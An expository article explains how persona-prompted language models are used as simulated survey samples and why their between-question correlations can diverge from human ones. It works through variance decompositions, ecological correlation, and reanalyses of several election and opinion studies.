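# Persona-prompted language models as simulated samples for human correlational findings

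## How one model is made to answer as many people

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. It can continue almost any text, including a questionnaire, so researchers in political science, psychology and marketing use it to imitate surveys. They describe a person to the model, instruct it to answer questions as that person, record the answers, and repeat this for other people. After a few hundred or a few thousand descriptions, they have a data file laid out like an ordinary survey's, but with the same model's answers in every row.

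A persona is a description of a person in the prompt (the text the model receives). A simulated sample is the set of answers one model gives under many personas. Other terms in the literature are "synthetic respondents" and "silicon samples". Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the second term in *Out of One, Many*, where they used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, to imitate respondents to American election surveys.

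Argyle and colleagues used many personas because people who write on the internet are not a representative cross-section of any country, so a model without a persona reflects a skewed mixture of writers. Write V for a vote and B for a person's background. The share of people who vote a certain way is then the sum, over all backgrounds, of P(V | B) × P(B), which is how people with that background vote times how common the background is. A model may have P(B) badly wrong and still have P(V | B) about right, so they took the backgrounds from a nationally representative survey and used the model only for P(V | B). This argument covers one answer at a time, but much of social science is about how two answers are related, such as whether people with higher incomes trust others more or whether extraverts report more pleasant moods. These are questions about between-person correlation, meaning whether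 people who are higher on one variable tend to be higher, or lower, on another.

### One simulated respondent

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, print one short prompt in full. They drew 14,000 respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, from the European Social Survey, which interviews probability samples of residents in each participating country. They turned each respondent into a persona of 31 lines. The printed example describes a woman of 47 who lives in a town or small city in Poland, has 14 years of full-time education, does paid work, shares a household with two other people, copes on her present income and reports good health. The other 21 lines give her personal values in the survey's own answer categories, such as "Very much like me" for making her own decisions and "A little like me" for being rich.

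An instruction above these lines tells the model to role-play as a consumer with these attributes. Below them is one survey question, in this example about worry over climate change, with five options from "Not at all worried" to "Extremely worried" and a request to return only the chosen option. If the model returns "Very worried", a short script matches the words to the list of options and records a 4. If the words match no option, it records a missing value. Each of the 15 questions is sent separately with the same 31 lines, and the process then repeats with another respondent's lines. Suchecki and Florès ran this procedure on two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, for 210,000 answers per model. They left the 15 questions out of the persona, but the real respondents had answered them, so each simulated answer can be compared with a human one.

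Some studies take the answer from the probabilities that a language model computes for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it produces any text. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, draw an answer at random according to the probabilities of the digits that stand for the answer options. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, ranked the options by probability to find the model's choice. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, had no access to these probabilities for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they let the models write freely up to a limit and took the first digit in the text.

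When a model generates text, a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most probable token. At zero it almost never does, so the same prompt sent twice should return nearly the same answer. At higher settings, one persona can give different answers on different runs. Two rows of a simulated sample can therefore differ because the persona descriptions differ or because the model randomly selected different tokens.

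### Kinds of persona

The shortest kind of persona prompt is the demographic profile. One of Bang and colleagues' profiles opens with "You are a 30-39 year-old White man living in the United States" and continues with his education, party and ideology. Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs in the first person: "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that use personas and found that researchers most often name gender, age and race or ethnicity, with political views close behind. Party and ideology are attitudes rather than demographic traits, so a profile that includes them gives the model much more information for answering political questions.

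A demographic profile may well come from a real person, but it would fit thousands of others. Some researchers copy far more from a single respondent, and the result is often called a "digital twin". The Polish woman's 21 value ratings are a small example. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025), a study of an economics experiment, supplied each person's answers to 65 survey items, either as a plain list of questions and answers or as a life story that GPT-4o wrote from the list. Both versions were in Korean, the language of the original experiment. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), a model first condenses a respondent's earlier answers into a profile of up to 1,500 words on beliefs, personality and decision habits. The profile is then used to predict the respondent's answers to other questions.

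An invented character has no real person behind it, so nobody can check whether it answered correctly. Researchers can only compare the pattern across characters with the pattern across people. Serapio-García and colleagues took 50 short self-descriptions from PersonaChat, a collection of dialogues, with lines such as "I've never met my father. My mother works at a bank." They combined these with different wordings of the instructions to produce 1,250 versions of each test. Petrov and colleagues used both 150 invented characters and 1,000 mostly demographic profiles of real people who had taken part in a British personality survey.

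Some studies give the model a life story instead of a list of traits. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), a model receives a person's sex, age, education and income and writes a biography of 120 to 150 words, with a name, hobbies, a family situation and a most memorable experience. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026), the researchers generate the story first, using questions from oral-history interviews, and then work out whom it could describe. A story that never mentions an age fits people of several ages, so they represent each storyteller's traits as probabilities. Suchecki and Florès did not let models write their personas. They argue that if a model had written the descriptions, part of the regularity in the answers would be coherence that the model itself had added. The objection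 seems right, and it applies to any persona that a model has added details to, including digital twins.

Some profiles contain personality scores. Most of these use the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists measure most often: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. A template in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) has a line for each trait between the demographics and the person's values, and one of the examples in Batzner and colleagues' review reads "Openness: Extremely High". Serapio-García and colleagues set traits to one of nine levels using 104 adjectives. If the questionnaire then measures extraversion, and the persona already states how extraverted the person is, the answers partly repeat what the researcher wrote in the prompt.

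### The statistics

Suppose five personas answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and their answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The question's marginal distribution is how often each answer occurs, ignoring all other questions. Here each answer occurs once. The variance measures how far the answers lie from their mean, and is the average of their squared distances from it. The mean here is 3, so the variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2. If all five personas had answered 3, the variance would be zero.

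Now the same personas, in the same order, answer a second question with 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4. Those who gave high answers to the first question mostly did so again. Pearson's correlation puts a number on this:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are a persona's two answers, and x̄ and ȳ are the means across personas. The value of r lies between −1 and 1, and in the example it is 0.8. Assigning the same five answers to the personas in the opposite order (4, 5, 2, 3, 1) changes r to −0.8 but leaves both marginal distributions unchanged. A simulated sample can thus match the distribution of answers to every question in a human survey while reversing the correlations between questions. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) therefore distinguishes three tests: whether the answers match those of particular individuals, whether each question's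 distribution matches, and whether attitudes vary together as they do among people.

For answers that fall into categories without a natural order, such as race or choice of candidate, researchers often use Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 and has no sign. Neither Cramér's V nor a correlation coefficient can be calculated for a question that everybody answers the same way. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had to leave such questions out of their comparison in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*.

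Psychologists rarely rely on one question. A scale is a set of questions, or items, whose answers they combine into one score. The Big Five Inventory, for instance, has 44 items ("I see myself as someone who is talkative") that form five scales. The items of a scale should agree with one another, and the usual measure of this internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

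When items rise and fall together, the total score varies much more than the items do separately, and alpha approaches 1. For ten items with equal variances, alpha is 0.81 if their average correlation is 0.3 and 0.53 if it is 0.1. Petrov and colleagues follow the common convention that an alpha of 0.70 is acceptable.

Alpha is calculated for one scale at a time, whereas factor structure is the way all of a questionnaire's items group across respondents. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying variables that would explain the grouping. For the Big Five Inventory, it should find five. Petrov and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which item belongs to which trait and measures how well the data fit that assignment.

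Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same respondents' answers to the same question on two occasions. Classical test theory treats an observed answer as a true score plus random error, and more error lowers this correlation. Bang and colleagues used a survey in which most people answered again after ten days. A simulated person's second answer is just another draw from the same answer probabilities, so they could compute the reliability exactly, as the variance between the personas' average answers divided by that variance plus the average variance within a persona. The human and simulated figures don't measure quite the same thing, because some people really do change their minds in ten days.

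### Three quantities under one name

A paper on simulated samples that reports a "correlation" may mean any of three things.

A correlation in a simulated sample may be between a persona attribute and a generated answer. Argyle and colleagues put eleven of a real respondent's survey answers into the prompt and had GPT-3 produce the twelfth. They computed Cramér's V between each real answer and the generated one, so GPT-3 supplied only one variable in each pair. They then compared these associations with the same ones in the human survey.

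The correlation may also be between generated answers that share a context, meaning one conversation or one continuous output. Bang and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-Sol all the questions for a persona in a single request, so the answer to question seven can depend on the six answers before it. Several respondents can also share a context. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, stresses the difference between grouping questions and grouping respondents. He cites applied studies that request thirty to fifty simulated respondents at once, and his own experiments indicate that this can inflate correlations.

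Lastly, the correlation may be between two answers generated in separate calls. Each request contains the persona and one question but no earlier answer, so the persona is the only thing in the prompt that links the two answers. Suchecki and Florès used this method, as did Petrov and colleagues, who sent 239,200 requests to cover 104 items, 1,150 personas and two models.

"Correlation across personas" means a correlation between two variables over a simulated sample, with each persona counted as one person. The coefficient looks the same in all three cases, so the type of correlation can be identified only from the study's design.

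### Two questions about the same numbers

Petrov and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can stand in for human participants. For that purpose, a simulated sample succeeds if its correlations reproduce the between-person correlations found in surveys of people.

Serapio-García and colleagues collected very similar data with a different aim, which was to establish whether a personality test measures something in the model. They used the invented characters to create the variation that their statistics required. But correlations across personas may not describe the model at all. If personas who score high on agreeableness score low on aggression, the model may simply have learned from its training text that agreeable people are seldom aggressive. A disposition of the model would be a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across contexts. The natural evidence for one is within-model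 consistency, meaning that one model's statements and behavior match on separate occasions when its persona is fixed or absent. In a simulated sample, the model stays the same and only the description changes from row to row, so it is far from obvious that a correlation over the rows is evidence about the model.

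## What a correlation across personas is made of

Critics report that answers in simulated samples differ too little from one persona to the next and correlate too strongly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found both faults when they had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires as Lithuanian employees. Low variance usually weakens correlations, but a model would produce both faults if it left out most of the differences among people who fit the same description.

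### Between personas and within them

Let P stand for everything in the persona, and let X and Y be the answers to two questions, say worry about climate change and support for reducing income differences. Many real people could share one P. E[X|P] is their average answer to the climate question, or, for a model, the average over many runs of the same prompt. Any single answer is this average plus a deviation from it, and the variance splits accordingly:

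Var(X) = Var(E[X|P]) + E[Var(X|P)]

Var(E[X|P]) measures how much the average of X varies between personas. E[Var(X|P)] is the residual variation, which is the average variance of X among people, or runs, with the same persona. The persona share, R², is Var(E[X|P]) divided by Var(X).

The covariance of X and Y is the average product of their distances from their means, and the correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). To split the covariance, write each answer as persona average plus deviation and multiply the two out. The products that pair an average with a deviation come to zero, because the deviations within any one persona cancel. What remains is the law of total covariance:

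Cov(X,Y) = Cov(E[X|P], E[Y|P]) + E[Cov(X,Y|P)]

The between-persona part, Cov(E[X|P], E[Y|P]), is positive when the kinds of people who worry more about the climate on average also favor redistribution more on average. The within-persona part, E[Cov(X,Y|P)], is positive when people who worry more than others with the same description also favor redistribution more than those others do. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the version for correlations:

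r = √(Rx² × Ry²) × r_between + √((1 − Rx²)(1 − Ry²)) × r_within

Here r_between is the correlation between the persona averages, and r_within is the correlation between the deviations, pooled over all personas. The persona shares determine the weights, so two samples with the same r_between and r_within can still show very different correlations if the persona accounts for more of the variance in one of them.

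### Separate calls and shared context

When the two questions are asked in separate calls, each answer is a random draw that depends only on the persona and its own question. For a fixed persona, an unusually high answer to one question does not help predict the other answer. The within-persona covariance is therefore zero for every persona, and so is r_within.

This holds only if P is the full text of the persona. If P is only the persona's party, two Republicans may still differ in age or income, and those differences can affect both answers, so r_within need not be zero. A regression on the persona's attributes has a milder form of the same problem, since it can miss the effects of combinations of attributes. The random draws must also be independent, which they may not be if the software uses the same random seed for every request.

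Correlations in human data do include a within-persona part, which comes from differences among people who match the same persona. For example, one of two Polish women with identical entries in all 31 lines of a persona may have lost her house in a flood, which could raise both her worry about the climate and her support for redistribution. The flood is not in the persona, and if a model receives one question at a time, an event it generates for one answer cannot carry over to the next.

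With a shared context, the model can do something similar. If the draw happens to make a persona extremely worried about the climate, that answer is in the context when the model generates the answer on redistribution, and it may produce one that fits. That makes r_within positive, but it could also be negative, for instance if the model varies its answers to avoid repetition. Other respondents' answers in the same context can have such effects too, as in T. S. Robinson's experiments. His comparison condition uses one request per respondent but still returns all nineteen of that person's answers together, so it does not guarantee an r_within of zero either.

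### An invented example

The numbers here are hypothetical, and both questions have the same persona share. Among people, each answer has a variance of 1. The persona accounts for 0.2 of it, the persona averages correlate at 0.8, and the deviations correlate at 0.05. So

r = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20

A model now answers the same questions in separate calls. Its persona averages also correlate at 0.8, but their variance is 0.45, more than twice the human figure. Random draws add only 0.19. The total variance is 0.64, well below the human 1, and the persona share is 0.45 / 0.64 = 0.70. Since r_within is zero,

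r = 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56

The model's answers vary less than people's and correlate almost three times as strongly, although r_between is the same in both samples. The variance figures are plausible, since Suchecki and Florès measured 0.468 and 0.147 for GPT-5-mini, also in units of human variance.

Their data also show excess correlation, and shared context cannot be the cause because they sent every question separately. They summarize the correlations among their 15 questions as a number of effective dimensions, which is nearly ten for people and about five for each model. This number depends only on the average squared correlation, so it can be converted back to a typical correlation, which is about 0.20 for people, 0.36 for GPT-5-mini and 0.38 for Gemini. The invented 0.56 is higher than all three, which suggests that an r_between of 0.8 is too high for an average pair of survey questions.

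Even a model that exactly reproduced the human distribution of answers, P(V | B), for every persona and question could still get the correlations wrong. In the invented example, separate calls would give 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 instead of 0.20, because the within-persona part would be missing. Argyle and colleagues' argument from P(V | B) therefore doesn't extend from single answers to correlations. Bang and colleagues built a sampler that comes close to this case. It uses no language model and draws each answer from the distribution of answers in the simulated person's party. Its correlations between questions from different issue areas reached only 0.49 of the human level. The shortfall is larger than in the invented example because party is a much coarser description than a full persona.

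Correct group distributions thus tend to produce correlations that are too weak. When correlations from separate calls are too strong, the model must have the distributions wrong, by leaving too little residual variation, placing the persona averages too far apart, or making those averages correlate too strongly across questions.

### Adding noise

An obvious remedy is to make the model more random, for example by raising the temperature. Suppose this raises the noise variance from 0.19 to 0.55 and leaves the persona averages unchanged. The total variance is now 1, the same as among people. The persona share falls to 0.45 and r falls to 0.36, closer to the human 0.20. Judged by total variance and r, the sample has improved.

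The drawback of the extra noise is that it lowers test-retest reliability, the correlation between repeated answers. In separate calls, this reliability equals the persona share, so it falls from 0.70 to 0.45. Bang and colleagues saw this trade-off in practice when they tried common ways of making personas more diverse. Correlations between issues fell, but so did the reliability of the answers.

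Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, estimated how much of the difference between people's survey answers is stable. They used Twin-2K-500, a survey in which roughly 2,000 participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. For each of 49 questions, they subtracted the average answer from each person's answer. Of the variance in these deviations, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise.

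They also used the participants' extensive earlier records, which covered demographics, personality, cognitive tests and economic preferences, to predict the deviations with a regression. It predicted 15.35% of the variance, leaving about 85% unexplained. About 46 percentage points of that remainder are stable, so roughly half of the human residual variation is individuality that even a long description misses. The split is approximate, since a better regression might predict more from the same records, but random draws seem unable to replace the stable half. In the invented example, a half-stable residual gives people a repeat-answer correlation of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60, compared with 0.45 for the noisy model.

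Ahn and colleagues also found that most stable individuality is specific to particular questions. Only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The other 54.8 came from question-specific deviations, such as liking jazz more than most people do but cilantro less. A person's liking for jazz adds to the variance of one question but probably adds little to its covariance with a question about food. This may be why correlations between unrelated questions are weak among people even though the answers themselves are fairly stable. When questions cover related subjects, specific deviations can still move together.

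### Personas that say nothing relevant

The example so far assumes that the persona is relevant to the questions. The personas might instead mention a pet and a favorite meal, while the questionnaire is about organization at work. If the persona averages then have a variance of 0.01 and the random draws a variance of 0.49, the persona share is 0.02. In separate calls, r = 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, which is close to zero even though r_between is still 0.8.

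A scale made of such questions would also have little internal consistency. If it had ten questions with equal variances, and every pair had the correlation just calculated, Cronbach's alpha would be 0.14. The table gives the same calculation for the other cases.

| Invented sample | Variance between persona averages | Residual variance | Persona share | r | Repeat-answer correlation | Alpha for ten questions |
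|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Model, relevant personas | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Same model, added noise | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Model, irrelevant personas | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The same model and procedure can therefore produce a sample that is far too neat or one that looks broken when only the relevance of the persona changes. A high alpha is not a sign of quality here either. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that over-coherent answers inflate measures of internal consistency beyond what the human data justify, as the difference between 0.93 and 0.71 in the table shows.

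At a temperature of zero, the irrelevant personas fail in a different way. There is almost no random noise, so the persona text determines nearly every answer, and the persona share is close to 1. But if answers differ across personas because of incidental wording, there is no reason to expect wording that raises the answer to one question to raise the answer to another. Then r_between and the correlation are both near zero.

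Shared context can hide a small persona share. Suppose the share is still 0.02, but the model answers all ten questions in one conversation and its deviations correlate at 0.3 because later answers follow earlier ones. Then r = 0.016 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.31, and alpha is 0.82. The questionnaire now passes the conventional threshold of 0.70, although the personas barely affect the answers. Good scale consistency from a single request is therefore weak evidence that the personas have produced distinct characters.

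### Range restriction and measurement error

Statisticians already have a standard account of what low variance does to correlations. Universities admit applicants with high test scores, and among the students they admit, the scores predict grades less well than they would among all applicants. This is range restriction. If selection on X multiplies its standard deviation by u, and Y follows X in a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among those selected is

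r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If we select a group from the people in the example, where r = 0.20, so that the variance of their answers to X is 0.64, the same as the model's, then u is 0.8 and r′ is 0.16. The model's correlation is 0.56. Selection lowers the correlation because it removes differences in X that were related to Y and leaves the scatter of Y around the regression line unchanged. The model's correlation is higher because its missing variance comes from the residual, where the two answers have little in common. Low variance alone therefore does not show whether the correlations will be too weak or too strong.

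Measurement error also weakens correlations. The psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904 how the observed correlation equals the correlation between the true scores multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For separate calls, r_within is zero, so the decomposition reduces to this formula, with the persona average as the true score and the persona share as the reliability.

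In the invented example, people's underlying attitudes are less tightly connected than the model's answers, even after correcting for careless responding. Spearman's formula can be rearranged to make this correction, dividing the correlation between questions by the repeat-answer correlation. This gives 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33 for people and 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80 for the model. People are still far less consistent across questions because the correction removes noise but not their stable individuality.

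Suchecki and Florès made a similar check on the persona share. Noise in the answers lowers a persona share, and dividing by the reliability corrects for it. They had no repeated human answers, so they calculated how unreliable people's answers would have to be for error alone to explain the gap between people and GPT-5-mini. For the median question, the reliability would have to be about 0.22, so more than three-quarters of the variance would be noise. Ahn and colleagues' figure of 38.8%, which comes from other questions and other people, is only about half that share.

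### Correlations of group averages

As the residual variation shrinks towards zero, the persona shares approach 1 and r approaches r_between, which is 0.80 in the example. This between-persona correlation is what we would get among real people if we averaged everyone who shares a description and then correlated the averages. Sociologists call a correlation between group averages or percentages an ecological correlation, and have long known that it can differ greatly from the correlation among individuals.

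The classic demonstration is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), by William S. Robinson (not the Robinson of the 2026 experiments). Many sociologists at the time had data on areas but not on individuals, so they correlated percentages across areas and drew conclusions about people. Robinson used the 1930 United States census, which allowed both calculations. Among individuals aged ten and over, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. The percentages of Black and illiterate residents correlated at 0.773 across the 48 states and at 0.946 across the nine census divisions.

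In his other example, immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country, so the correlation between being an immigrant and being illiterate was positive across persons (0.118). Across the nine divisions, it was negative (−0.619). Both correlations are possible if immigrants had settled mostly where illiteracy among everyone else was low.

Robinson's equation relating these numbers rearranges the decomposition above, with the area in place of the persona. The total correlation combines the correlation between areas with the average correlation within them, and the weights depend on how much of the variance lies between areas. For race and illiteracy that share was small, at most about 0.21 (0.203 / 0.946) if the average correlation within the divisions was not negative. The correlation was 0.946 between division averages but 0.203 among persons, mainly because most differences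 between persons lie within the divisions. Averaging removes those differences, and so does a model that gives every persona something close to the typical answer for its description.

He also explained why the correlation rises when small areas merge into larger ones. Merging reduces the share of variance that lies between areas, which strengthens the ecological correlation more than the growing diversity within each area weakens it. If the same holds for descriptions of people, the averages for short demographic profiles will be more tightly correlated than those for 31-line personas. A model that gives the typical answer for each description would then overstate human correlations more with short profiles than with the longer personas.

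There is some direct evidence that models answer in this way. Suchecki and Florès used a regression on the human data to estimate the average answer for each persona. These averages correlated at 0.59 with Gemini's answers and 0.55 with GPT-5-mini's, but only 0.44 with the real respondents' own answers. The models' answers are therefore closer to the typical answer than real people's are. But 0.59 is well below 1, so the models' averages are not simply the human ones, and their r_between may also differ from the human value. T. S. Robinson, who cites the other Robinson's paper, raises the possibility that models carry relationships between groups over to individuals, but does not test it.

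Some evaluations deliberately compare ecological correlations. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) averages each demographic subgroup's answers to each question in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and correlates the questions across subgroups. It then compares these correlations with those computed the same way from the models' answers. Both sets use subgroup averages, so the method is a sound test of r_between. But it cannot detect missing residual variation, because averaging removes that variation from the human data, so a model that gave every member of a subgroup the same answer could pass.

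## Correlations in simulated opinion surveys

Large public surveys are a convenient test for simulated samples because one data file supplies both the personas and the human answers to compare with. Simulated correlations can be judged by whether they have the same sign as the human ones, the same order of strength, or the same size.

Suppose three pairs of questions correlate at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 among people and at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in a simulated sample. The signs and the order are right, but every value is three times too large. A researcher choosing which questions to include in a study could still use these results, but one deciding how many people to interview could not. Researchers often summarize the match by correlating the list of human values with the list of simulated ones. In this example that correlation would be 1.0, because tripling every value in one list does not change its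 correlation with the other.

### GPT-3 and the 2016 election survey

Argyle and colleagues used twelve questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), covering gender, race, age, education, church attendance, feelings on seeing the American flag, interest in politics, whether the person discusses politics, ideology, party, turnout and vote. They combined turnout and vote into one variable for the analysis, leaving eleven. The prompt presented all but one of a respondent's real answers as an interview, and GPT-3 supplied the missing answer. They repeated this for every question and each of 4,270 respondents, then analyzed the 1,782 respondents for whom both the survey and GPT-3 had given valid answers to every question.

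They measured association with Cramér's V, which compares a table of counts with the table that two unrelated variables would produce. Take 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats, of whom 40 Republicans and 10 Democrats vote for Trump. If party made no difference, each of the four cells (party by vote) would hold 25 people, so every cell is off by 15. Squaring these differences, dividing each by the expected 25 and adding them up gives χ² = 36. Then

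V = √[χ² / (n × m)]

where n is the number of people and m is one less than the number of categories of whichever variable has fewer. Here V = √(36/100) = 0.6. Because V has no sign, it cannot show whether GPT-3's relationships pointed the right way, but other evidence suggests that the main political ones did. In a separate test with a similar set of background facts, GPT-3's predicted votes for 2016 agreed with the respondents' own reports in 87% of cases.

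On average, the GPT-3 values of V were 0.026 lower than the human ones, and Argyle and colleagues call the correspondence "stunning". But positive and negative errors cancel in that average, and the typical error in either direction, calculated from their published values, is about 0.05. Even that understates the error, because 20 of the 110 comparisons involve age. Cramér's V rises by chance when a variable has many categories, and Argyle and colleagues seem to have treated every year of age from 18 to 90 as a category. With 1,782 people, such a variable would have a V of about 0.20 even with an unrelated variable. Nearly all the values for age are close to 0.20, in both the human and the GPT-3 data. Without age, the typical error is 0.063 and the average human association is only 0.15.

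The errors also have a pattern. The table shows the associations for six pairs of variables. Among people, four of these associations are strong and two are close to zero.

| First and second variable | People | GPT-3 generates the second | GPT-3 generates the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party and vote | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Ideology and vote | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Discussing politics and political interest | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
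| Ideology and church attendance | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Flag feelings and discussing politics | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Church attendance and discussing politics | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Six pairs that don't involve age have a human V of at least 0.25. The V was lower with GPT-3 for all six, whichever variable in the pair it generated. The average for these pairs was 0.36 among people and 0.25 with GPT-3, about a third lower. The order of the pairs by strength was still roughly right.

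Random noise probably explains part of the shortfall. At the temperature Argyle and colleagues used, 0.7, GPT-3 understated the associations by an average of 0.026. When they lowered the temperature to 0.001, it overstated them by an average of 0.059, as we should expect if less noise means a larger persona share. GPT-3 also gave every respondent's race as white at the lower setting, so the researchers had to drop race from the comparison.

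GPT-3 did much worse on some of the marginal distributions. At 0.7, 52% of its simulated voters chose someone other than Trump or Clinton, compared with 8% in the survey, and 76% of its sample was male, when the real figure was 48%. A simulated sample can evidently reproduce associations fairly well and still be useless for forecasting an election.

The comparison was also easier than it looks, because GPT-3 supplied only one variable in each pair, so noise could affect only that one. The prompt for a vote also included the respondent's party and ideology. Argyle and colleagues also calculated V between pairs of generated answers, and describe the pattern as highly similar though noisier. But the prompt for each of those answers included the respondent's real answers to the other questions, which a prompt containing only a demographic profile would lack.

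### The same test in other configurations

A researcher repeating this test must choose a model, a temperature, a prompt style and which facts to include in the prompt. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried 66 combinations of these choices on 500 of the ANES respondents. He used GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3, and presented each respondent's answers as an interview, a narrative or a bulleted list. Half of the combinations included all the remaining answers, and the other half left out most of the political ones.

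Only 53 of the 66 configurations gave usable results for all eleven variables, partly because some models refused to state a person's gender, age or race. Cummins found that the correlation between the simulated and human values of V ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 data. When he stopped asking for gender, age and race, all 66 configurations were usable, but the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.86. None of these configurations is unreasonable, so a researcher who tried just one could have formed almost any opinion of the method.

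The configuration that best matched the human order of V values, scoring 0.84, had a typical error of 0.09 in their size. The original GPT-3 data matched the order less well, but its typical error was only 0.05, smaller than that of any usable configuration. Part of the difference in error may be due to sample size, because chance pushes V up in small samples, and one usable configuration had complete answers for only six respondents.

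Cummins also examined one correlation, between belief in a just world (the view that people get what they deserve) and a preference between white and Black Americans. It was 0.26 among 85 people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across 232 usable configurations. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, full demographics and one question per request, it was zero at a temperature of 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. The sign therefore depended on the temperature, and researchers seldom have a reason for the temperature they choose.

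The human correlation is also subject to chance, because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split them in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, only slightly less than the typical configuration's error of 0.26. The configuration that most often came closer to one half's correlation than the other half did used no demographic information and a separate request for each scale. All 85 simulated respondents therefore had the same prompt, and nothing in it could link a respondent's two scores. If the random draws were independent, this configuration did well by luck, which is not surprising among 232 configurations.

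A researcher can guard against such luck by choosing the configuration on half of the human data and testing it on the other half. Cummins tried this for both problems. The best configuration for the eleven election variables scored 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second. The best configuration for the single correlation missed by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.38 in the second. A few hundred respondents seem to be enough to check the order of many associations. Checking the size of one correlation requires a human sample large enough to estimate it directly, which leaves little need for the simulation.

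*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with another large American election survey and found similar problems with prompt wording, as well as weaknesses in the results for subgroups. These weaknesses matter because a correlation between a persona attribute and an answer depends entirely on differences between such groups.

### Regression coefficients

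Political scientists report regressions more often than pairwise associations. A regression coefficient measures how much an answer changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same, such as how much warmer Democrats feel towards immigrants than Republicans of the same age, race and income. In 2023, political scientists ran a large comparison of coefficients from human survey answers and from answers simulated with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They used "feeling thermometers", on which respondents rate their feelings towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

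Their personas came from 7,530 people who took part in the ANES in 2016 or 2020, and combined demographics with ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. ChatGPT rated sixteen groups for each persona in a single request, and they repeated every request 30 times. The simulated means were fairly accurate. Each was within one standard deviation of the human mean for that group, although that is a loose standard because people's ratings vary so widely. The simulated means also ranked the groups from most to least liked in nearly the same order as the human means.

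The coefficients were much less accurate. Of those estimated from ChatGPT's answers, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of these, or about 15% of all coefficients, had the opposite sign. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate, and the effect of party was too strong. The errors were worse for other characteristics, such as age and income. Even the sign, the weakest of the three standards, is therefore unreliable outside the obvious political relationships.

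They used the average of each persona's 30 ratings in these regressions, which reduces noise. If the invented model from earlier gave 30 answers per question, averaging them would shrink its random variance from 0.19 to about 0.006. Its persona share would rise from 0.70 to 0.99, and the correlation between its two answers from 0.56 to 0.79, so correlations would look even neater. But averaging does not systematically raise or lower regression coefficients, and they used only the first of the 30 ratings to calculate uncertainty. The 48% figure is therefore not a product of averaging.

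Even among single ratings, the spread was too narrow. They showed the practical cost with a calculation of statistical power, the probability that a survey will detect a change that has really happened. In 2012, partisans rated their own side 47.4 points warmer than the other side on average. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether this gap has grown since. The number of respondents needed is roughly proportional to

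(standard deviation of the gap / growth of the gap)²

In ChatGPT's simulated ratings, the gap grew by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1. In the ANES, it grew by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. Based on the simulated figures, a researcher would need 33 respondents for a 99% chance of detecting the growth. Based on the human figures, they would need about 300, and with only 33 real respondents their chance would be about 30%.

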